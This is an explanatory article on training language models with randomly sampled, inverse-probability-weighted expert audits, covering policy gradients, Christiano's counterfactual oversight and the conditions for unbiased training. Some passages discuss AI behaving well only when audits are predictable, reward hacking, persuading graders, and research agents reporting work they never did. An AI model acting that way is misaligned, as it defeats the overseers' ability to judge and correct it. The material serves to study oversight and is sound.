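# Random spot-checking of model outputs as a source of training signal

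## Background: how rewards train a model and why expert judgment is scarce

Random spot-checking is a proposed method for training AI models on work that only an expert can grade. The expert judges a small random share of the model's outputs, and the training procedure gives those verdicts extra weight to account for the outputs nobody judged. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. Companies that build language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use reinforcement learning after first training the models on large amounts of text. Spot-checking might work there because each update to the model averages over many outputs, and a random sample can estimate an average.

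### From a reward to a change in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each choice is partly random. Each possible response y to a prompt x therefore has a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy and write it π(y | x). The reward R(x, y) is a number that measures how good response y is for prompt x. It can come from a person, a test program or another model. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest average reward over prompts and the responses the policy generates.

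Nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are far too many possible responses. A trainer can, however, sample some responses and estimate which way to move the model's parameters θ, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The formula is

∇J(θ) = average of [ R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J(θ) is the expected reward, and ∇J(θ) is the policy gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises expected reward fastest. The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the score, the direction of parameter change that makes the sampled response more likely. The policy gradient is the average of reward times score over the model's responses.

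Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the full derivation. For one prompt, expected reward is the sum over all responses of π(y | x) × R(x, y). Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient is the sum of R × ∇π. By the chain rule, ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π × ∇ log π. Substituting this turns the gradient into the sum of π × R × ∇ log π, which is the average of R × ∇ log π over responses drawn from the model. Averaging reward times score (∇ log π) over a sample of those responses therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, which is correct on average over the random draws, though any single estimate may be far off.

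The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, so the calculation is the same however the grader arrived at the number. The formula can use a professor's verdict just as well as the output of a test program.

### An example with two answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the model gives the right one with probability q = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the logistic function of a single parameter θ. The score is 1 − q when the model gives the right answer and −q when it gives the wrong one. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) uses the same kind of two-output unit as an illustration.

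Suppose q is 0.2, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. When the model gives the right answer, reward times score is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the trainer adds the full 0.8 to θ, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.20 to about 0.36. When the model gives the wrong answer, the reward is 0, so θ doesn't change. Each update is therefore either 0.8 or 0, and the average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.16. This equals q(1 − q), the exact slope of expected reward at q = 0.2.

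Trainers usually subtract a baseline b from the reward before multiplying by the score. The difference is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the sampled output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Here is what several baselines do in the example.

| Baseline b | Update after the right answer | Update after the wrong answer | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
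| 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the constant multiplies the score, which averages to zero: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0. This holds for any policy, since the probabilities of all responses must add up to one and any increase in some of them has to cancel against decreases in others. Han and Hu state that the baseline may vary with the prompt, and may even be random, but given the prompt it must be independent of the response it applies to.

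The baseline does change the variance, which measures how widely individual estimates spread around their average (the standard deviation in the table is its square root). A baseline of 0.2, the average reward here and a common kind of choice, cuts the standard deviation by a quarter. A baseline of 0.8 reduces it to zero, but only because this example has just two answers. With a baseline of 2, in the last row, the estimate is still unbiased but can be a poor guide over a short run of training, because every right answer pushes the model away from the right answer. The average comes out correct only because wrong answers are four times as common and push the other way.

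### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

The procedure described so far is essentially REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Each parameter changes by a learning rate times the advantage times the score. Williams proved that when all parameters share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward.

REINFORCE uses each batch of outputs for one update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which makes several updates from the same batch. After the first update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, so PPO multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It then clips that ratio to a narrow band, 0.8 to 1.2 in the paper's preferred setting, so that pushing an output's probability beyond the band in the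 favoured direction brings no further gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The version with no limit averaged −0.39, because a very poor result on one task pulled its average below zero. PPO normally takes its baseline from a second network, a value model, which predicts the reward to come.

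For a language model, that second network is about as large as the first. GRPO, introduced in the paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops it. The trainer samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the paper's run), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer receives the result as its advantage. If four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping. Dividing and clipping both change how much a given reward counts, which complicates a method that relies on exact weights.

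### Where the rewards come from

All three algorithms take the reward as given. For some tasks it is easy to get, because a program can check outputs millions of times by running code against unit tests or comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution. Training on such automated checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) credits RLVR with large gains in mathematical reasoning, logic puzzles and code. It contrasts these with "fuzzy" tasks, such as diplomacy, moral philosophy and AI alignment research, where no program can settle whether the output is good.

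In their experiments, they trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments, with a much stronger model scoring the outputs in place of a human expert. Training directly on these scores produced gains of 39 and 18 points, but it took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. A language model can supply that many scores, but if a human specialist needed an hour for each, the same run would require some fifty people working full time for a year.

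### Oversight as a question of cost

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that this kind of shortage deserves more attention. Scalable oversight is the problem of telling whether an AI's action is good, with methods that keep working as the AI becomes very capable. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is an AI that takes too many actions for people to investigate them all thoroughly, even though a human would understand any one of them after enough investigation. People who discuss scalable oversight tend to picture an AI whose actions no human could ever understand.

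A project therefore has to set a review budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem the reviewers will catch. One example in the comments on the post is an AI that fixes a bug and submits the new code for review. The reviewer has to rate the work and check whether it is harmful, for instance by opening a security hole. That may mean reading the tests, the surrounding code and the full record of what the AI did. The reviewer only has to judge how good this fix is and doesn't need to know the best possible one.

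Shlegeris concedes that some actions could be so subtle that a project's entire budget would not be enough to evaluate them, so that "too expensive to evaluate" would in practice mean "impossible to evaluate". He finds it implausible that dangerous actions by early transformative systems would be that subtle, because he expects those systems to be not that much smarter than people. He gives no data for this judgment. Spot-checking depends on it too, since carefully reviewing one output in a hundred does not help if careful reviewers still get it wrong.

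Shlegeris infers that if large models learn more from each example, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels (his word for the verdicts, scores or preferences that oversight produces) and pay far more for each to get higher quality. Suppose a project has 1,000 expert hours and 100,000 outputs. Experts would have 36 seconds per output if they reviewed them all, but an hour per output if they reviewed a random 1 percent. In a code review, that extra time could let an expert find a security hole that they would miss by skimming the change.

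He also distinguishes two ways in which oversight of adequate quality can fall short. Throughput is too low when the budget does not buy enough labels. Latency is too high when labels arrive so late that AI agents sit idle waiting for approval of a risky action, or the model has already changed by the time its earlier behaviour is judged. Reviewing fewer outputs helps with throughput but does not shorten the time each review takes.

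### Cheap judges and expert verdicts

The obvious way round the shortage is to use a cheap judge, meaning any automated grader that can score every output, such as a test suite or a language model with a grading prompt. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, says automated reviewers can triage papers and write plausible feedback at almost no marginal cost, but finds weaker grounds for trusting them. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) calls expert evaluation the most credible way to assess research but also "expensive, slow, and noisy", citing a correlation of only about 0.41 between human reviewers.

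Cheap judges can have high error rates even on tasks that sound easy to check, such as whether an AI agent completed an errand on a website. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the graders built into three benchmarks with a stronger automated verifier. The built-in graders passed more than 20 percent of the attempts that the stronger verifier marked as failures. Passing a failed attempt inflates a benchmark score, but it does more damage in training because the policy gradient makes the model more likely to repeat the failure.

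Ye and Benton observed this when they replaced the expert's scores with those of a judge no stronger than the model in training. The expert rated the outputs higher for a while and then lower, even as training continued to optimize that judge's scores. By stopping just before the decline, they kept 8 percent of the gain from expert scoring in the story-writing task and 39 percent in the research-planning task.

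For some work, a cheap judge can't start until an expert has set the criteria. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for extending their own papers, and gave the resulting 15 problems to AI agents. One problem was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm tolerates before its output fails. Questions like that have no reference answer, and about half of the problems had no single number to optimize. Lee and colleagues did use an automated judge, but only after the scientists had spelled out the conditions a submission had to meet for each problem.

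Nine agents wrote 135 papers in total. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check of basic integrity, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that didn't match the agent's logs. Yet the papers looked like research. The scientists' conditions are also only minimum requirements, so an expert in the field would still have to judge whether a paper that met them all was any good.

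## The proposal: judge a random few outputs and weight them up

Instead of handing the grading to a cheap judge, a trainer can keep the expert and draw lots for which outputs the expert sees.

### The procedure

For each output, training goes as follows.

1. The model produces an output for a prompt.
2. A random number generator tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. The trainer chooses p, the audit rate, in advance.
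3. On heads, an expert examines the output carefully and returns a verdict r. This examination is an audit. On tails, nobody looks.
4. The trainer records a reward of r/p if the expert audited the output, and zero otherwise.
5. The training algorithm uses the recorded reward as it would use any other.

Suppose an AI coding agent fixes bugs, and the expert gives 1 to a sound fix and −1 to a fix that opens a security hole. With an audit rate of 1 percent, the recorded reward is +100 for an audited sound fix, −100 for an audited fix with a hole, and a placeholder of 0 for every unaudited fix. In plain REINFORCE with no baseline, an output with a reward of zero doesn't change the model's parameters.

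Dividing by p makes up for the outputs nobody judged. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 fixes, of which 9,000 are sound and 1,000 have holes. An expert who judged them all would give a total reward of 8,000. At 1 percent, the expert sees about 100 fixes, typically 90 sound ones and 10 with holes, and (90 − 10) / 0.01 is again 8,000. An unlucky draw might contain 86 sound fixes and 14 with holes, for a total of 7,200, but the estimate is right on average. The same holds for the policy gradient, under conditions stated in the proof.

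This rule, inverse-probability weighting, is much older than language models. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) applies it to a learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took and has to estimate the payoffs of the others. The learner divides the observed payoff by the probability of taking that action and enters zero for the rest, which gives an unbiased estimate for every action. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call random audits with this correction a natural default for training language models when a thorough check costs too much to run every time. In their experiments, though, the audits correct a cheap verifier that has already scored every output.

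If every output has the same chance p of an audit, multiplying by 1/p in plain REINFORCE has the same effect as raising the learning rate by that factor. The weights matter when audit rates differ, or when the audited reward has to be added to another reward on the same scale. For example, a trainer might audit 10 percent of the fixes that touch login code and 1 percent of the others. Without weights, the login fixes would have ten times their proper influence on training. Weighting each login verdict by 10 and each other verdict by 100 corrects this.

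### Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, developed the idea of consulting people at random in several posts. He started from the problem of supervision, not from policy gradients. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, on the website Arbital, he asks how people could oversee a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment. The usual options are to let it act alone, have it follow a human's instructions, or have a human watch and override it when necessary.

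Christiano also describes a system that, each time it needs human feedback, has a very small random chance of consulting a person, say 0.001 percent. When it does, it gives the person the context. In every case, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and uses that prediction in its decision. At this rate, a system that makes a million decisions would consult someone about ten times.

Christiano is concerned that simple goals can lead to bad decisions. A trading system with the rule "buy whatever will probably cost more tomorrow" might buy an asset that is about to be frozen, or make a purchase that is illegal or unethical. A person would object to such a trade on seeing it, but can't list every possible objection beforehand or approve each trade as fast as the machine makes them. Consulting the person only rarely removes most of the time pressure. The answer can arrive long after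 the decision, so the overseer can spend hours judging what the machine decided in seconds. One person can also oversee many machines. Christiano notes that a group could fill the role too, or in the extreme case a whole democracy.

Christiano gives two reasons to consult people even though the system acts on a prediction. People who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and the predictor needs real answers to learn from. He expects the number of answers needed to depend on how capable the system is. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can work out that dropping them would be unwelcome without seeing many examples of dropped boxes. A weaker system would need to ask more often, although many similar systems could share the answers.

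The weak point is the predictor. With a good one, any failure is either a rare prediction error or something the human would have got wrong too, but a poor one will lead the system to make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended a $50,000 grant for Christiano to study the approach. His project summary on the institute's website, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), sets two tasks: preventing harm from wrong predictions about the operator, and helping the operator oversee work too complex for an unaided person to reason about.

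Christiano's proposal uses a coin flip without a 1/p weight, because the predictor learns from the person's answer as an example of what the person would say, not as a reward.

### Why the sample should be random and continuous

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, Christiano describes the same scheme in terms of ordinary machine learning. A team normally collects and labels some data, trains a system on it, and deploys the system. Two well-known problems are that the world can change, making the training data less and less relevant, and that the system can learn to rely on a coincidence in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere.

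A coding agent could run into both. Suppose its developers trained it on their own code, where short fixes happened to be the sound ones, and then gave it to customers in whose code short fixes tend to skip a security check. An agent that had learned to prefer short fixes would do well in every test on the developers' code but badly on the customers' code. The customers might later switch to a software library that isn't in the training data.

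Christiano proposes to keep labelling a random sample of the live data, choosing the sample only after the system has acted. Any piece of work may then become a training example, so the examples contain the customers' code, the new library and the misleading short fixes in the same proportions as the work does. He argues that if the system can't predict which cases will be sampled, there cannot be any noticeable difference between the data it trains on and the data it sees in use. Good behaviour on the sampled cases then implies good behaviour on the rest.

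The audits must be unpredictable. If they always fell on a Monday, training could produce an agent that writes careful fixes on Mondays and careless ones the rest of the week, and the audits would never reveal it. Christiano doubts that anyone would need a cryptographically secure random number generator in practice, and thinks simpler precautions would usually be enough. He is more interested in whether there is a solution that would still work for very powerful systems.

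The guarantee is about proportions, and a small sample can still miss rare cases. If one task in 10,000 involves an unusual kind of payment, an audit rate of 1 percent will produce about one verdict on such payments per million tasks. The system also needs time to adapt when its work changes. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates Christiano's idea for AI systems that only answer questions, and warns that such a system might perform very badly, "possibly in a malign way", while it adjusts to a change.

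Dai's version also produces the label differently from spot-checking. Someone works out the correct answer without seeing the system's answer, and a simple program measures the distance between the two, so the system has no chance to persuade a human grader to give it a good score. Dai first argued that this made reward hacking impossible, but backed away from the claim after a commenter objected that the measuring program is part of the physical world and open to tampering. Spot-checking lacks even the protection against persuasion, because the expert has to read the output to judge it.

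### When the reward costs more than the work

Christiano applied the argument to reinforcement learning in his writing on reward engineering, the job of turning what people want into a reward function. Designers usually write a fast function that can score any action, such as one that gives 1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it. A function that captured everything people care about would be very complicated, and could take far longer to compute than the agent takes to choose an action. Designers are then tempted to use a simple substitute. Christiano objects that this changes the problem, because the agent learns to do well on the substitute.

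He would keep the hard-to-evaluate reward as the goal and use the easier substitutes only as hints. The agent would train by semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which it sees the true reward on only some of its attempts. A human overseer could then work out those rewards case by case, since judging one action is easier than writing a fast function that judges them all. For example, an expert can tell whether a given bug fix is sound without being able to write a program that recognises sound bug fixes.

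Christiano also proposes a method very close to inverse-probability weighting, though for a different purpose. When a few decisions matter far more than the rest, he suggests training on them more often than they naturally occur and scaling down their rewards by the same factor, so that their total contribution stays correct. The same reasoning applies to auditing login code more often and giving each verdict less weight.

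He suggests that a slower judge may be good enough, even if imperfect, as long as the agent can't predict which of two outcomes with the same expected reward people would really prefer. An expert who makes unpredictable mistakes could meet this standard, but one who always misses the same kind of security hole could not, because an agent might learn to exploit that mistake.

### Verdicts as rewards and verdicts as training data

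Semi-supervised reinforcement learning leaves open what to do with the attempts that nobody judged, and the answer depends on how the verdicts are used. The procedure at the start of this section uses the verdict as the reward, while the counterfactual loop uses verdicts to train a predictor of the expert's judgments. A predictor can also supply the reward in training, by estimating the score the expert would give each output.

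Suppose the coding agent produces three faulty fixes. The first writes users' passwords to a log file, and the expert audits it and gives it −1. The second leaks passwords in a slightly different way. The third looks tidy but loses data when two people save at the same moment, a fault no audit has found so far. Neither of the last two is selected for audit. With an audit rate of 1 percent and invented but plausible predictor scores, the rewards might be as follows.

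| Fix | Expert's verdict | Reward if the verdict is the reward | Reward if a predictor supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs passwords | −1 | −100 | −0.9 |
| Leaks passwords another way | none | 0 | −0.7 |
| Loses data when two people save at once | none | 0 | +0.8 |

When the verdict is the reward, the two unaudited fixes have no effect of their own. The agent may still become less likely to leak passwords in the second way, because the large penalty on the first fix changes parameters involved in producing both. The expert will audit about one in a hundred fixes that lose data, and each audited one will also receive −100. Their average reward is therefore the correct −1, but the agent learns nothing from them until one is audited. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) similarly describes methods that learn only from cases with a known reward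 as unbiased but often inefficient and highly variable, because they discard the other cases.

The predictor penalises the second password leak at once because it resembles one the expert has already rejected. But it also rewards the fix that loses data, so the agent will produce more fixes like it. Later audits may reveal the error and correct the predictor. A random sample of verdicts makes the predictor's training data representative, but the predictor can still misjudge individual outputs, and training favours the ones it overrates.

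Most training on human feedback has used a predictor of that feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues judged that using human feedback directly as the reward would be "prohibitively expensive". They instead trained a reward predictor, with feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its predictor as a reward model.

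### How far a predictor can stretch the labels

A Google DeepMind team has since shown that a reward model can be trained with far fewer labels than usual. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote sixteen responses, the algorithm picked two, and a rater chose the better one. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the model did as well as one trained on 200,000 with the standard offline method. That method collects all its choices on responses from the original model, fits the reward model once, and only then trains the language model.

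Part of the gain came from updating both models after every 64 choices, so that the labels covered the kind of responses the model was currently writing. The rest came from selecting more informative pairs to label. A hundred small networks predicted each choice, and the algorithm sent the rater the pair on which their predictions varied most. The team projects that a million choices would be as effective as a billion under the offline method, but that figure extrapolates well beyond the data.

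The reward model supplied most of the training signal. In a simpler version of the algorithm, which sent the rater random pairs, each of the rater's choices led to updates on eight ordered pairs of responses. Only two of the eight were sure to be the pair the rater had compared, once in each order, and half came from a fresh set of prompts. Even for the compared pair, the update used the reward model's estimate of how likely one response was to win, not the rater's actual choice.

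This is good evidence for using verdicts to train a predictor, but it doesn't test spot-checking with the verdict as the reward. None of the four algorithms that Asghari and colleagues compare weights a verdict by 1/p, and the best one picks its questions deliberately rather than at random. They also tried updating the language model without a reward model. The best attempt did somewhat better than the offline method but much worse than their own, which suggests that using each verdict only once, as a reward, wastes much of the information in it.

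The rater was also simulated, using a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same reward model scored the trained models. A neural network may predict another network's choices more easily than a human specialist's, so the savings could be smaller with real experts. At an hour per comparison, 20,000 labels would still take ten specialists a year.

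## Why the signal is right on average, premise by premise

The claim that random audits give the right training signal on average rests on a rule from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, showed how to estimate a total from a sample in which some units were more likely to be selected than others. The weights are the same as in spot-checking. If a statistician surveys one shop in ten and one factory in two, each shop in the sample counts as ten shops and each factory as two. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, credit Hansen and Hurwitz with the matching 1943 result for samples that can include the same unit more than once. Both results require every unit's chance of selection to be known and above zero.

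Spot-checking is like a sample survey in which the model's outputs are the population and each audit is an interview. De Waal and Scholtus point out that a sample survey can be seen as "missingness by design", since the statistician chose at random which answers not to collect. The verdicts on unaudited outputs are missing in the same way, so the proof doesn't depend on guessing what they would have been.

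### The proof

Let Z be 1 if the expert audits an output and 0 if not. Let p be the chance that Z is 1, which may differ from output to output, and let r be the expert's verdict. The recorded reward is then Zr/p. For a single output, averaging over the coin toss gives

average of Zr/p = p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r

The policy gradient multiplies each reward by the score, ∇ log π(y | x). The score is fixed once the model has produced an output, and the coin doesn't affect it. The average of Zr/p times the score over coin flips is therefore r times the score. Averaging this over the model's outputs gives the policy gradient ∇J(θ), the same quantity the trainer would estimate by auditing every output. In a batch of n outputs, the trainer adds up the contributions and divides by n, counting the unaudited outputs too.

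The earlier example with two answers confirms this. The model gave the right answer 20 percent of the time, the score of that answer was 0.8, and the exact gradient was 0.16. With an audit rate of 10 percent, the model gives the right answer and has it audited 2 percent of the time. The recorded reward is then 10 and the update is 10 × 0.8 = 8. Otherwise the update is 0. The average update is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16, which equals the exact gradient, although 98 percent of the updates are zero and the rest are fifty times too large. The next section covers this variance.

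*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the same proof for a related quantity, the gradient of the probability that a response passes an automated check but is wrong. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* gives a version for rewards in general, called r-IPS (IPS stands for inverse propensity score). r-IPS was designed for settings such as online shops, which observe every click but only some purchases. In r-IPS, the chance of observing a reward depends only on the context, which for a language model is the prompt. In the proof above, it can also depend on the output.

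To see what can go wrong, suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways, with a patch that changes a few lines or a rewrite that replaces the whole function. If it chooses a patch with probability q, and q depends on a single parameter as in the earlier example, the average update is

q(1 − q) × (average recorded reward of patches − average recorded reward of rewrites)

Training therefore favours whichever kind of fix has the higher average recorded reward. The expert gives 1 to a sound fix and −1 to a faulty one. The audit rate is 1 percent unless stated otherwise.

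### Conditions on the audit coin

Every output needs some chance of being audited. Suppose the bugs are hard, so that patches average a reward of −0.2 and rewrites −0.6, and the experts never audit rewrites because they take too long to read. Every rewrite then gets a recorded reward of 0, which is higher than the average for patches, so the agent learns to write more rewrites even though they are worse. Weighting the verdicts can't correct this, because there are no verdicts on rewrites to weight.

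A zero audit rate is harmless only where the trainer already knows the reward. Moya and colleagues never audit responses that the automated check rejects. This is safe in their analysis because they assume that the check accepts every correct response, so any rejected response must be wrong, and it isn't one of the accepted errors they are counting. Their guarantee would not cover an accepted error that had no chance of being audited.

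The trainer also has to know the audit rate p, and an error in p matters when it differs between outputs. Suppose patches earn an average reward of 0.5 and rewrites 0.8, and the trainer sends 1 percent of each to the experts. The experts, short of time, return half the rewrites unread. The true audit rate for rewrites is now 0.5 percent, but the trainer still multiplies by 100, so the average recorded reward for rewrites is 0.4 and training favours patches. If the experts had returned half of everything unread, both averages would have halved and rewrites would still have scored higher.

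Survey statisticians meet this problem in opt-in online polls, where nobody knows how likely each person was to take part. They can estimate those chances or predict the missing answers, but both methods depend on a model that may be wrong. A trainer who tosses the coin doesn't need such a model, as long as the experts finish every selected audit.

The coin flip must also not depend on the quality of the output, except through information that the trainer used to set p. Suppose 10 percent of patches and 20 percent of rewrites are faulty, so their true average rewards are 0.8 and 0.6. Faulty patches tend to fail at once, and customer complaints lead experts to audit them at four times the normal rate. If the trainer still multiplies by 100, each faulty patch counts four times on average. The average recorded reward of patches falls to 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is below the 0.6 for rewrites,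 so training favours rewrites.

A trainer can still audit suspicious outputs more often. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on measuring how often AI agents succeed, lets the audit probability depend on anything recorded beforehand, including an automated judge's verdict. The evaluator has to fix the rule before the audits begin, and among cases with the same recorded information, the random choice of which to audit must not depend on the true outcome. For instance, a trainer could audit 20 percent of the fixes that a test suite flags and 1 percent of the others. The paper also allows a second wave of audits under a different rule, as long as the evaluator assigns each case to a wave before drawing any audits and without regard to its true outcome.

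The random decisions to audit different outputs need not be independent. Li and colleagues prove this for training that subtracts a group's mean reward from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a fixed batch in which audits correct a proxy reward, the expected gradient depends only on each output's audit probability times the correction it would receive. An expert can therefore examine all sixteen answers to one prompt and none to another, which may save reading time. The average gradient stays the same, although its noise can change.

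### Conditions on the verdict, the update and the outputs

The first line of the proof shows that the recorded reward averages to r, the reward experts give, whether or not r is correct. If a fix deserves 0.5 and experts give it 0 or 1 equally often, the average is still right. If they always give 1 to fixes with a certain timing fault, the average recorded reward for those fixes is 1, however many the experts audit. Moya and colleagues assume that audits reveal exact labels, and their result does not cover systematic mistakes. A later section discusses errors in the experts' verdicts.

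The update must be linear in the reward, meaning that a reward ten times as large has ten times the effect. GRPO's update is not linear because it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Suppose the expert has audited one fix in a group of four and found it sound. The recorded rewards are 100, 0, 0 and 0 if that fix's audit rate was 1 percent, and 10, 0, 0 and 0 if it was 10 percent. The audited fix gets an advantage of about 1.73 in both cases, because the division cancels the weight. A later section covers this and other departures from linearity.

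Finally, the outputs have to come from the current policy. A method is on-policy if it improves the same policy that generated the data, and off-policy if the data came from a different one (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Training can become off-policy if an expert needs a week for each verdict and the model keeps changing in the meantime.

Suppose patches average −0.2 and rewrites −0.4, and the agent now chooses patches 20 percent of the time. The correct average update is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, towards patches. But the verdicts that have just arrived are for an older version that chose patches half the time. Using the current scores, 0.8 for a patch and −0.2 for a rewrite, the average update comes to

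0.5 × (−0.2) × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) × (−0.2) = −0.04

which pushes the agent towards rewrites. The scores average to zero only over outputs from the current policy. Here the old data contain too many patches, and each carries a penalty.

A second weight, the probability ratio that PPO also uses, corrects this. The ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for patches and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for rewrites, and multiplying the two terms by these numbers gives 0.032 again. The r-IPS formula includes both this weight and the one for audits. This weight also requires the old policy to have had a nonzero chance of producing every output, since a kind of fix it never wrote cannot appear in the data.

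Top-p sampling, a common setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step, can also break the on-policy condition. In one of their training environments, Li and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens, which together made up 95 percent of the probability, but computed the scores as if no token had been dropped. The scores no longer averaged to zero, although the model itself had not changed. The researchers measured how far the scores pointed in the direction that makes cheating more likely. The averages for every class of response, including correct ones, were between +27 and +63 with top-p sampling and between −11 and +3 without it.

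### One audit rate for everything

If all these conditions hold and every output has the same audit rate, dividing by p does very little. Suppose the agent writes n fixes and the experts audit m of them. The estimated gradient is

(1/n) × sum over audited fixes of (r/p × score) = (m/np) × average over audited fixes of (r × score)

The number of audits m is close to np, so the factor m/np is close to 1. With 10,000 fixes and a rate of 1 percent, the trainer expects 100 audits. If the coin selects 93, the weighted estimate is 0.93 times the plain average over those 93 fixes. *Unequal probability sampling*, an online textbook chapter, shows that the weighted estimate reduces to the ordinary sample mean when the sample size is fixed in advance.

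A trainer could therefore drop the weight, discard the roughly 9,900 unaudited fixes and get nearly the same update from the audited ones alone. Uniform spot-checking also saves no expert time compared with generating fewer outputs, because the training signal would be about as good if the agent wrote only 100 fixes and the experts judged all of them. The other 9,900 are worth having if the agent was writing them for customers anyway, or if an inexpensive judge can score them. Otherwise they use computing time without adding information about which fixes are good.

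Subtracting a baseline from every recorded reward gives unaudited outputs an update too. With a baseline of 0.8, an audited sound fix gets an advantage of 99.2 and every unaudited fix gets −0.8. The agent becomes slightly less likely to repeat each unaudited fix, though nobody has found anything wrong with it. These small updates average out, so the estimate remains unbiased. The trainer can avoid them by subtracting the baseline from the verdict before applying the weight, which gives (1 − 0.8) × 100 = 20 for an audited sound fix and 0 for an unaudited one.

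Unaudited outputs carry information when they have some other reward. Li and colleagues compared two runs that chose audits in the same way and also used an automated check. One run trained on everything, and the other dropped every group of answers that had not been audited. Both nearly eliminated cheating and got similar shares of answers right during training. But answers in the second run grew to an average of 1,148 tokens, against 749 in the first, and 34 percent of its responses to new problems contained no answer, almost always because they had reached the length limit. Each method was run only once, and the audits targeted particular groups, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with random audits.

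### Two audit rates

The weight becomes essential when audit rates differ. Suppose a team audits 1 percent of patches and 10 percent of rewrites because rewrites seem riskier. 90 percent of patches are sound, which gives an average verdict of 0.8, and 75 percent of rewrites are sound, which gives an average of 0.5. The agent writes 5,000 of each, and the number of audits and their results exactly match the expected values.

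| | Patches | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 1% | 10% |
| Fixes audited | 50 | 500 |
| Found sound | 45 | 375 |
| Found faulty | 5 | 125 |
| Total reward without weights | 40 | 250 |
| Weight | 100 | 10 |
| Total reward with weights | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Average per fix without weights | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Average per fix with weights | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With weights, the average update is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.075, towards patches. Without them, it is 0.25 × (0.008 − 0.05) = −0.0105, towards rewrites. The agent learns to prefer the kind of fix that fails more often, because the experts reward it more often. Raising the learning rate only makes it learn this preference faster. If most verdicts were negative, the error would instead push the agent towards the kind that experts seldom examine.

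Subtracting a constant from every recorded reward doesn't help, since it lowers both averages equally. A trainer who drops the unaudited fixes and subtracts the average audited verdict, about 0.53, does get the right direction here, because patches are above that average and rewrites are below it. But this can fail with three kinds of fix. Suppose the agent writes all three in equal numbers. The best kind averages 0.8 and is audited 1 percent of the time, while the other two average 0.6 and 0.2 and are each audited 10 percent of the time. The average audited verdict is then about 0.42. The best kind contributes 0.01 × 0.38 = 0.0038 per fix, but the second-best contributes 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018, so its share grows faster.

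### Adding audits to another reward

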